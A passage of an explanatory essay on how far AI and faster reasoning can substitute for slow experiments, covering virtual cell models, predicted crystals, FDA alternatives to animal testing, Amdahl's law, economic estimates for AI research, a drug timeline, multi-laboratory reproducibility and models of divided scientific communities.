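| Number of genes that a typical change clearly affects | About 500 for Illumina, 122–136 for the third-placed team | 22–44 |

The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of what distinguishes each type. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

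Automating the modelling does not remove this need for data. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) let AI agents work on the contest for 34 days with occasional guidance from a researcher. The agents ran 4,550 computational tests and raised their preliminary score from 0.10 to 0.23, at a cost of about $7,700. Their baseline averaged the responses of related cell lines, and two of their later advances came partly from adding data from more public experiments.

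*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports a more encouraging result. CellGemma is a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles and then on results from 15,905 perturbations. It predicts only how each response differs from the average, so it can't do well by repeating the average. Because repeated experiments also disagree, the paper scores the model against the best result possible given that noise. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49% of this achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar scope.

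The team also used CellGemma to choose experiments. CAR T cells, which are engineered immune cells, can kill a tumour only if its cells display a marker they recognise, and some thyroid cancers display too little of one such marker, GPNMB. CellGemma computationally screened 15,000 compounds for any that might increase GPNMB. In laboratory tests, some of the chosen compounds did so and helped the CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' conclusion therefore no longer holds for every model, but a model that misses half of the achievable signal is better suited to choosing experiments than to replacing them.

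### Crystals on paper

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that the company considered the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which supports the predictions, but they had not used GNoME to find them.

Good data are much scarcer for materials than for many other subjects, according to *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), so GNoME learned mainly from calculations. Its neural network imitates density functional theory, the approximate way of solving the quantum equations, and DeepMind checked the network's candidates with the full calculation. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds has lower energy. The calculation assumes perfect order at absolute zero and does not show whether a chemist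 could make the crystal in a furnace. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements.

Few of the predicted crystals that laboratories have deliberately made were clearly new. The A-Lab reported 41 new materials, but critics argued that none was new. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, generated designs for a very stiff material. A laboratory made one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and its stiffness was within about 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that chemists had described the same compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

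A better example is a search for battery materials by Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They used computers to narrow 32 million candidates to 18, and in 2024 reported making and testing a new family of compounds that conducts both lithium and sodium. Its formula is Na*ₓ*Li₃₋*ₓ*YCl₆, which gives a known lithium compound at *x* = 0 and a known sodium compound at *x* = 3, so the new materials are interpolations between the two.

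### Replacing animal tests

Governments also have to decide when a prediction is good enough to replace an experiment. Companies normally test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, but animal tests are also imperfect predictors. In 2006 six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had been safe in monkeys. In monkeys, the type of immune cell that caused the reaction lacks the antibody's target. Researchers later reproduced the immune reaction with human cells in a dish.

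American law has explicitly allowed alternatives to animal testing since 2022. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. The agency encourages companies to submit results from computer models, lab-grown human tissue, and organs-on-chips, which are small devices that keep human cells alive under a flow of fluid. The plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, a common type of drug that binds to a chosen target. These are a sensible starting point because companies have developed them for decades and animals often respond to them differently from people.

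The plan requires a company to state exactly which question a method is meant to answer and show that its answers are reliable for people, so the company can't simply replace its animals with software. A 2022 organ-on-a-chip study by the company Emulate is an example of this kind of evidence. It tested 27 drugs whose effects on patients' livers doctors already knew. The chips correctly identified 87% of the harmful drugs and flagged none of the safe ones, although the test included only a handful of safe drugs. Calculating either figure required knowing which drugs had injured patients.

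In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance under which makers of antibodies with a single target could often shorten or drop the usual six-month studies in monkeys. A typical antibody programme may use more than 100 monkeys, which can cost up to $50,000 each. In March 2026 the agency issued a broader draft on how to validate alternatives to animal testing. The drafts describe what the agency is likely to accept, but they do not abolish animal testing or approve computer models as a general substitute. Some of the reduction in monkey testing requires no new method of prediction, because past antibody programmes had shown that the longest studies seldom revealed a new danger.

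### How many experiments can prediction remove?

Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, thinks that removing experiments is the most important thing AI can do for science. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026), she argues that researchers have plenty of ideas, and that testing them takes most of the time and money. An AI that only suggests more ideas, such as GNoME with its 2.2 million crystals, adds to the number of candidates without making the good ones easier to find.

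Her remedy is the neural operator, a type of network that her team invented. An ordinary network takes a fixed grid of numbers, whereas a neural operator learns to turn one continuous function into another, such as today's temperature at every point into tomorrow's. It can therefore learn from coarse and fine data together. Its designers can also add known physics to the quantity that training minimises:

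total error = (mismatch with the data) + λ × (violation of the equations),

where λ sets how much the equations count.

The skydiver example shows how the second term helps. At 25 seconds the fitted curve has her accelerating upwards at about 14 metres per second squared, while the equation for a falling body requires a downward acceleration. Training would penalise that curve heavily, even with no measurements after four seconds. But a neural operator can extrapolate correctly only where its equations are right. If they leave something out, the operator will miss it, as a simulation would.

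Anandkumar's most persuasive example is a medical catheter. Bacteria swim up these tubes against the flow and infect patients. Her team trained a neural operator to predict how the shape of the inner wall affects the fluid and the bacteria, then used it to search for a better shape. The new design reduced contamination about a hundredfold, and the team needed one set of physical experiments instead of a long series of prototypes. The physics of slow flow in a tube is well understood, so this is close to the ideal case for computation.

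She accepts that purely data-driven models extrapolate badly and are often overconfident. She also accepts that predictions get worse for proteins unlike those in the training data, and that some weather models miss events too rare to appear in the record. FourCastNet, which her team built, relies on ERA5. A sceptic might say that such models still depend on experiments, though on ones already done.

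That objection is right about where the knowledge came from, but it understates how useful the old experimental results are now. DeepMind has released about 200 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for each one in the Protein Data Bank in 2020. At $100,000 each, determining them by experiment would cost $20 trillion. Nobody would have paid for that, so most of these structures would otherwise have remained unknown, and relatively few of the predictions replace planned experiments. Structural biologists still add more than ten thousand new structures to the archive every year.

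A field without such an archive has to build one before it can expect similar savings. Illumina (2026) credits its win in the cell contest to its Billion Cell Atlas, a programme of experiments that alters genes in more than 200 human cell lines and records how each responds.

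## How far faster thinking can make up for slow experiments

Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the project still takes 0.6/1,000 + 0.4 = 0.4006 of the original time, so it finishes only about 2.5 times as fast. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about dividing a program among many processors. For a project in which thinking takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster,

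speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*), so even an infinitely fast mind could not finish this project more than 2.5 times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would be possible only if experiments took up less than 1% of the time.

Amdahl's formula treats the waiting as fixed, but better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments or the time each one takes. If it divides the waiting by *q*, then

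speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*)/*q* + *p*/*s*].

With *q* = 10, the project finishes about 25 times as fast instead of 2.5. Once thinking is very fast, the speedup depends almost entirely on *q*, and "thinkism" amounts to the belief that *q* has no limit.

### Six substitutes for experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that *q* could be large. They make the case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They accept Amdahl's point, which they illustrate with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, 60 of which are spent in the shop. But they list six ways thinking can reduce the need for experiments.

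One way to make up for slow experiments is to find the answer in old data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to robots that learn to move in simulation. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that a drone trained in simulation had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The team had first corrected the simulator with measurements from a few real flights, far fewer than the drone would have needed to learn by trial and error in the air. But engineers know the equations of flight well, while biologists have no comparable equations for a whole cell.

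A clever investigator might also find a faster test that is just as reliable. HIV researchers measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood, which shows within months whether a drug is working. They trust this measurement because earlier trials followed patients until they became ill or died. Cardiologists once relied on a similar shortcut without checking it. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients given one of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular beats, so measuring heartbeats alone could not have revealed that they were killing people.

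Many weak tests can sometimes replace a strong one. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. This fails when the tests share a flaw. For example, testing the antibody TGN1412 on more monkeys would not have revealed its danger to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest combining many tests into one complicated experiment and leaving a fast mind to untangle the results. Laboratories already do this when they pool blood samples, which works best when few samples are infected. If exactly one of 1,000 samples is infected, ten tests on overlapping mixtures are enough to find it. But if each sample has an even chance of being infected, there are 1,000 bits to learn and each yes-or-no test supplies at most one, so the laboratory needs about 1,000 tests however clever its analysts are.

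The fifth suggestion is to build devices that run tests faster. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, or one that responds to radio signals, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory. This could shorten the wait for the drugs, but not the time a drug takes to work in a patient.

The Human Genome Project is their example of people finding and removing such bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. That is a speed-up of only 15%, but the planners had already counted on better machines. Those machines raised the share of the genome that the project had sequenced from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months around 1999 and 2000. Sequencing suits this approach because laboratories can read millions of DNA fragments at the same time. About 8% of the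 genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, was still missing in 2003. Biologists completed it only in 2022, with instruments that could read much longer pieces.

Finally, an investigator can skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. More precisely, a test satellite launched in 1977 had a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days and measured how fast the clock ran. The rate matched Einstein's prediction to within about 1%, so they switched the correction on. The design let them launch before they had settled the question, but they still did the experiment.

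Yudkowsky and Soares cite space probes as evidence that people think harder when experiments cost more. Programmers release half-working software and then fix it, whereas probe designers try to get everything right first and include general-purpose tools for experiments they have not yet thought of. NASA's InSight lander shows how this can fail. It carried a self-hammering spike meant to dig up to five metres into Mars and measure the heat coming from below. The designers had tested the spike in several kinds of artificial Martian soil, but the real soil clumped together and did not grip it. Engineers spent nearly two years trying to get the spike to dig, including by pushing on it with the lander's robotic arm, and gave up in January 2021 with its top just below the surface.

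*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short answer to the same question, adds that an AI could compare many routes to a goal and take the one that needs the fewest experiments, even if people would have chosen another. It also says that running experiments in parallel doesn't help much when each depends on the results of the one before. A project that needs ten such experiments, each lasting a month, will take ten months even with a million laboratories.

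### Limited and unlimited returns

Economists have a standard way to describe how well one input can replace another. If *T* is the amount of thinking, *E* the amount of experimentation and *a* the weight on experiments, then

research output = [*aE*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*T*ʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher when the inputs replace each other more easily. When one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other, a cost-minimising organisation shifts the ratio of the two by σ%.

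If σ is below one, *r* is negative, so *T*ʳ shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Output then approaches *a*¹ᐟʳ*E* and cannot exceed it without more experiments. If σ is above one, *r* is positive, and output grows without limit as *T* grows. Amdahl's formula is the special case in which σ is one half. With *a* = 0.4 and a fixed amount of experimentation, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity σ | Output from 1,000 times as much thinking | Output from unlimited thinking |
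|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 15 times | 39 times |
| 0.9 | 33 times | 3,815 times |
| 1 | 63 times | Unlimited |
| 2 | 375 times | Unlimited |

How far the elasticity is below one matters a great deal, because a limit of 3,815 times the present output isn't much of a constraint. An elasticity well above one is hard to believe for most of science, because the formula then gives some output even with no experiments. At σ = 2, removing every experiment would reduce the 375 in the table only to 360.

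### Estimates for AI research

Nobody has measured this elasticity for science as a whole, but two economists have tried to estimate it for AI research, where most experiments consist of training a model on a computer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating it without more computer chips. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

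The first estimate compares computing power with staff. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of this shift gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

They then supposed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The number of such experiments a company can afford is

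(computing power for research) ÷ (computing power to train a leading model).

Leading models grew so quickly that the price of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With experiments priced this way, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

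The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to below one, at 0.89, when they calculated computing prices differently.

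Researchers may be able to predict how a large model will behave from a small one. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. A fixed reduction in experiment size does not change the elasticity, but an AI that kept getting better at these predictions could keep running more experiments without more chips. Companies would still have to train some large models to check the predictions.

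*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn more by assigning researchers and computing power to teams at random, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. They offer no new estimate of the elasticity, but they do estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would speed up even with no more people or chips. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it is rising.

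*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution below one between research tasks, but does not model shortages of computing power for experiments.

### A century of biology in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratories. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He considers instead the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. More intelligence may not help if something else is lacking, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

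Amodei lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expects most of them to weaken over time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments this year might later find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. In the economists' terms, the elasticity would be higher over a decade than over a month.

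He predicts that such an AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". His argument rests on a few broadly useful tools, such as CRISPR gene editing and new kinds of microscope. He guesses that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His reasons are that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, that many could have been made years earlier, and that they often come from small projects. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a general editing tool.

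In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, since many projects could run at the same time.

His tenfold speed-up is less extreme than it may sound. In a project that is 40% waiting, thinking a hundred times as fast would produce it if the waiting also shrank to a little under a quarter of its present length. For clinical trials, he argues that much of the delay comes from drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed in each group of a simple trial is roughly

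16 × (variation between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²,

so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Better drugs would therefore be quicker to test as well as more useful.

Sceptics can object that Amodei's evidence comes from hindsight. In the 1980s nobody had the databases of viral DNA that researchers later used to work out CRISPR's purpose, even if the discovery looks overdue now. The same few people may also keep making discoveries because they have the best-equipped laboratories. And a tenfold increase in new tools would not produce a tenfold increase in cures if biologists still had to spend years using each one.

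People who expect more from AI object that there is no basis for putting the limit at about tenfold. Human brains are all roughly the same size, yet the best scientists learn far more from the same data than average ones do, so a mind that isn't limited by the size of a skull might go much further. This is a good reason to doubt any particular limit, but it doesn't show how much an AI could learn before it had to wait for an experimental result.

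### One drug from computer to patient

Rentosertib shows how much time AI has saved so far in a complete project. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
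| February 2021 | It chooses the molecule |
| November 2021 | The first healthy volunteers take a very small dose |
| June 2023 | Phase 2, the first trial in patients, begins |
| June 2025 | Insilico publishes the Phase 2 results |
| September 2026 | The first patient takes the drug in Phase 3, the large final trial |
| November 2028 | The last patient joins (planned) |
| December 2029 | First results (planned) |
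| September 2030 | Approval (planned) |

*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the planned dates. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first Phase 3 patient, so on this schedule approval would come about four years later.

Even the early stage required laboratory work. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that this stage took about 18 months. The first molecules blocked TNIK well, but laboratory tests showed that they barely dissolved and that liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. The team redesigned them and tested the best one in cells, mice and rats. According to Insilico Medicine's July 2026 announcement, its programmes make and test only 60 to 200 molecules each, and companies normally need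 two and a half to four years to get this far.

Insilico therefore saved 1 to 2.5 years. If approval comes on schedule, the project will have taken nearly 11 years, so AI will have made it about 9 to 23% faster. Even if the early stage had taken no time, the project would still have taken more than 9.5 years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after choosing a molecule, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

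But slow biology accounts for little of the remaining time. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2 and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase 3, a total of 64 weeks. Much of the rest is spent finding patients. Insilico plans to recruit 320 people at about 50 hospitals over 26 months, or one patient per hospital every four months. With four times as many hospitals recruiting at the same rate, it could finish in less than seven months. That would require money, organisation and enough patients with a rare disease, but no new science.

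A cleverer analyst could not have skipped Phase 3 either. In Phase 2, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This result is promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and it ended too soon to show whether the benefit lasts or rarer side effects appear.

If everything except the 64 weeks of treatment took no time, the project would run about nine times as fast, close to Amodei's tenfold speedup. To go much faster, researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts how patients will be doing a year later, and they would first have to follow patients for a year to check it.

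## Why many local viewpoints help

Insilico's Phase 3 trial will use about 50 hospitals because no single hospital has enough patients. Using many hospitals also reduces the risk that the result depends on something peculiar to one hospital's patients or staff. Investigators who work separately collect data in different surroundings, using instruments with different errors. They also start from different assumptions, so some may keep studying a rival explanation while most people favour another.

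### The same experiment in several laboratories

Biologists who test a treatment on animals usually keep everything else as constant as they can, using animals of one strain and age housed in identical cages. This makes small effects easier to see, but the result may hold only under those conditions. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues resampled 440 published studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer to find out how much this matters (*Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, 2018).

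They began with 50 studies of whether cooling a rodent after a stroke limits brain damage. On average, cooling shrank the damaged area by 47.8%, which they took as the true effect. A computer then picked one study at random and drew 12 treated and 12 untreated animals from the range of results the study reported. From these it calculated the effect and a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100. It did this 100,000 times, and then drew the same number of animals from two, three or four studies at once.

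| Laboratories | Intervals that contained the true effect | Experiments that missed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

Suppose that laboratories differ from one another by a typical amount τ and individual animals by σ. An average over *n* animals in *k* laboratories then has a typical error of

√(τ²/*k* + σ²/*n*).

Using more animals in one laboratory shrinks only the term that contains σ. The confidence interval from a single laboratory also reflects only that term, so a larger study puts a narrower interval around the same wrong number. Voelkl and colleagues found that, with one laboratory, larger samples made the intervals miss the true effect more often. An interval that contains the true effect 48% of the time instead of 95% is roughly a third as wide as it should be.

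The 50 studies also differed in species, strain and procedure, so laboratories that followed a common plan might disagree less. They would probably still disagree somewhat. In 1999, John Crabbe and colleagues found systematic differences between three laboratories that tested the same strains of mice under conditions matched as closely as possible. Some of the improvement in the table comes from wider intervals, which are less precise but reflect the uncertainty better. Very small experiments can also miss more effects when they are split among laboratories. With only 12 animals in total, the share of missed effects rose from 30% with one laboratory to 36% with three.

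One laboratory can get some of the benefit by itself. *Improving reproducibility in animal research by splitting the study population* reports that running an experiment in small batches a few weeks apart, instead of all at once, made the results more reproducible in about half of the comparisons between mouse strains. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) had three laboratories run the same experiment with one experimenter and again with three. Adding experimenters did not bring the laboratories' results closer together, apparently because experimenters within a laboratory differed less than the laboratories did.

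### Sixteen values for the strength of gravity

Unlike mice, the constant *G* in Newton's law of gravity should be the same everywhere, but laboratories still disagree about its value. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the reference list that physicists use, combines 16 measurements into a value of 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. Six of the measurements are below, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

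| Laboratory | Method | *G* | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, Florence, 2014 | Clouds of cold atoms | 6.67191 | 0.00099 |
| JILA, Colorado, 2010 (later corrected) | Two hanging masses | 6.67260 | 0.00025 |
| HUST, Wuhan, 2018 | Torsion balance, timing its swing | 6.674184 | 0.000078 |
| HUST, Wuhan, 2018 | Torsion balance on a turntable | 6.674484 | 0.000077 |
| BIPM, near Paris, 2014 | Torsion balance hung from a strip | 6.67554 | 0.00016 |
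| BIPM, near Paris, 2001 | Earlier version of the same balance | 6.67559 | 0.00027 |

The highest and lowest values differ by 0.055%, although the stated errors of the most precise experiments are only 0.0012%. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates that the 16 values scatter about 3.5 times as widely as expected from their stated errors. If those errors were right, the probability of so much disagreement would be less than one in 10³². The CODATA committee multiplied every error by 3.9 before averaging the values.

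The two results from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) show why repeating the work in one place would have hidden the problem. In 2001 its physicists measured *G* in two ways with one balance, letting the strip twist freely and holding it still with an electric force, and the two answers agreed. The physicists then replaced most of the apparatus and measured again. *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new value was only 7 parts per million below the old one. But both were about 220 parts per million above the value CODATA recommended in 2014.

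If each measurement has a random error σ and an error *b* that is the same every time, the average of *n* measurements has a typical error of

√(σ²/*n* + *b*²).

Comparing the repeats reveals σ but not *b*. Someone who knew only the BIPM results would have thought they knew *G* ten times better than they did. The other laboratories' values showed that at least one laboratory was wrong, but not which one.

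In 2016 BIPM shipped its balance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment there as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of *G*. Stephan Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one so, according to NIST, he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and seal that number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024.

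The team's value, published in April 2026, is 6.67387, about 0.025% below the French figure of 2014 (0.0235% in NIST's announcement) and much nearer to the recommended one. The same balance gave clearly different results in two laboratories. We can't tell which change caused the difference, because the NIST team also replaced the suspended disc and rewrote the software, as Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* explains.

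The NIST team also used both copper and sapphire masses, which gave a clue that more measurements with copper alone would not have. Kumar compared the twisting force when the balance moved freely with the force when electricity held it still. The free reading was higher by about 1.9 trillionths of a newton metre with either material, although gravity twisted the balance more than twice as hard with copper. An error in the instrument's scale would have grown with the force, so the fixed difference points to a small extra push unrelated to gravity, which distorts the weaker sapphire signal more.

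Laboratories in different cities can also share a mistake. Many groups have calculated *G* from the time a balance takes to swing. In 1995 the Japanese physicist Kazuaki Kuroda showed that the wire's slight internal friction makes this method overestimate *G* by a fraction of

1/(π*Q*),

where *Q*, as with the sapphire crystals, measures how slowly the motion dies away. For a wire with a *Q* of 2,000 the error is 0.016%, in Wuhan as much as in Maryland. If the errors of *N* laboratories have a correlation of ρ, averaging their results leaves

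√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

of one laboratory's error. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred laboratories still leave 71% of it. A few laboratories that use different methods are therefore often better than many that use the same one.

### Dividing people between rival ideas

Different assumptions matter most when nobody yet knows which idea is right. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community can do better if some members work on an idea that everyone thinks is probably wrong.

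Suppose ten chemists are trying to solve a problem. Method A is the right one with probability 0.7, and otherwise method B is. If a method is right, *n* chemists using it will succeed with probability 1 − ½ⁿ. A chemist who simply wants to use the right method will choose A. If all ten do, they will succeed about 70% of the time, and the last few will add almost nothing. If four of them switch to B, the probability of success is

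0.7 × (1 − 1/64) + 0.3 × (1 − 1/16) ≈ 0.97.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce this kind of split. If everyone using the successful method has the same chance of succeeding first, a chemist who wants the credit will divide each method's probability of success by the number of people using it. B then becomes attractive because fewer chemists are using it. In this example, seven chemists settle on A and three on B, and together they have a 96% probability of success.

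A director who could assign the chemists would get a slightly better result than the chemists get by following their own ambition. But the director would have to know the probabilities, at least roughly, and be willing to pay four people to work on something that will probably fail.

### When it helps to hear less from colleagues

Kitcher's chemists know the probabilities from the start. In the model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted from one by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, investigators have to learn the probabilities, and all of them can abandon the better option too soon.

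Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one actually works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. The model then repeats these steps:

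1. Each doctor gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. She updates her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability in the light of evidence.

Only patients who take the new drug supply useful information. If the new drug is better but every doctor comes to favour the old one, there will be no further evidence to correct the mistake.

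A doctor who is 52% confident in the new drug might give it to 1,000 patients and see 485 recover, 16 fewer than the expected 501. About one batch in six is at least this unlucky. Her odds change by a factor of

(0.501/0.499)⁴⁸⁵⁻⁵¹⁵ ≈ 0.89,

which lowers her confidence to 49%, so she goes back to the old drug. If all her colleagues see the same batch, everyone who only slightly favoured the new drug may drop it at once. But if the doctors form a ring and each hears from just two neighbours, the rest go on testing it, and their results may eventually change her mind.

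*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) compared rings with groups in which everyone hears from everyone, and also tried every possible network of six people. Groups with more connections agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug.

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They varied the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the batch size from 1 to 6,000 patients, and the group size from 4 to 100 doctors. The ring was noticeably more reliable only when the groups and batches were both small and the drugs were almost equally good, and in other cases it was only slower.

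Batches of patients are more likely to mislead when the two drugs are closer in effectiveness. If the new drug works 50.1% of the time, fewer than 500 patients will recover in 46% of batches of 1,000, making it look worse than the old one. This happens in 25% of batches if the new drug works 51% of the time, and in fewer than one in a thousand if it works 55% of the time, which is too rare to persuade a whole community. When the drugs are nearly equal, larger trials also help, and they don't require keeping anyone uninformed. Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

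Zollman (2025) now says that network structure and belief have no simple relationship. The trade-off may also be avoidable. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites work in which people who explored separately at first and pooled their findings later did better than groups with any fixed set of connections.

### The bacteria in the stomach

Zollman's best-known example is the cause of stomach ulcers. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed excess acid, while a few suspected bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. Research on the bacterial explanation almost stopped. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a stomach sample. He and Barry Marshall reported in 1984 that all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers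 had these bacteria. Later trials showed that killing the bacteria stopped most such ulcers from returning.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues for varied teams of AI agents over a single one. It says that "small pockets of dissent" kept the bacterial idea alive. On this reading, Palmer's study was the misleading batch that everyone saw.

The history does not fit the model very well. Palmer's result came from using a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, not from bad luck. Warren used a silver stain that makes them stand out. Examining a thousand more patients in Palmer's way would have given the same result, so his problem was closer to BIPM's than to the unlucky doctor's. The acid theory was not simply wrong either, since drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers, and most people who carry the bacteria never develop an ulcer.

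In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. If so, the rapid spread of Palmer's result cannot have caused them to abandon it. Warren saw something unexpected in tissue that new flexible endoscopes had made easy to collect. He did not belong to a group that had preserved the bacterial explanation. A better example of an isolated dissenter is John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958. He couldn't get his results published, so his isolation mostly kept other doctors from learning about them.

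### Can a varied group beat the ablest people?

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a stronger claim in 2004, that under certain conditions a randomly chosen group of problem solvers will outperform a group of the best individual solvers.

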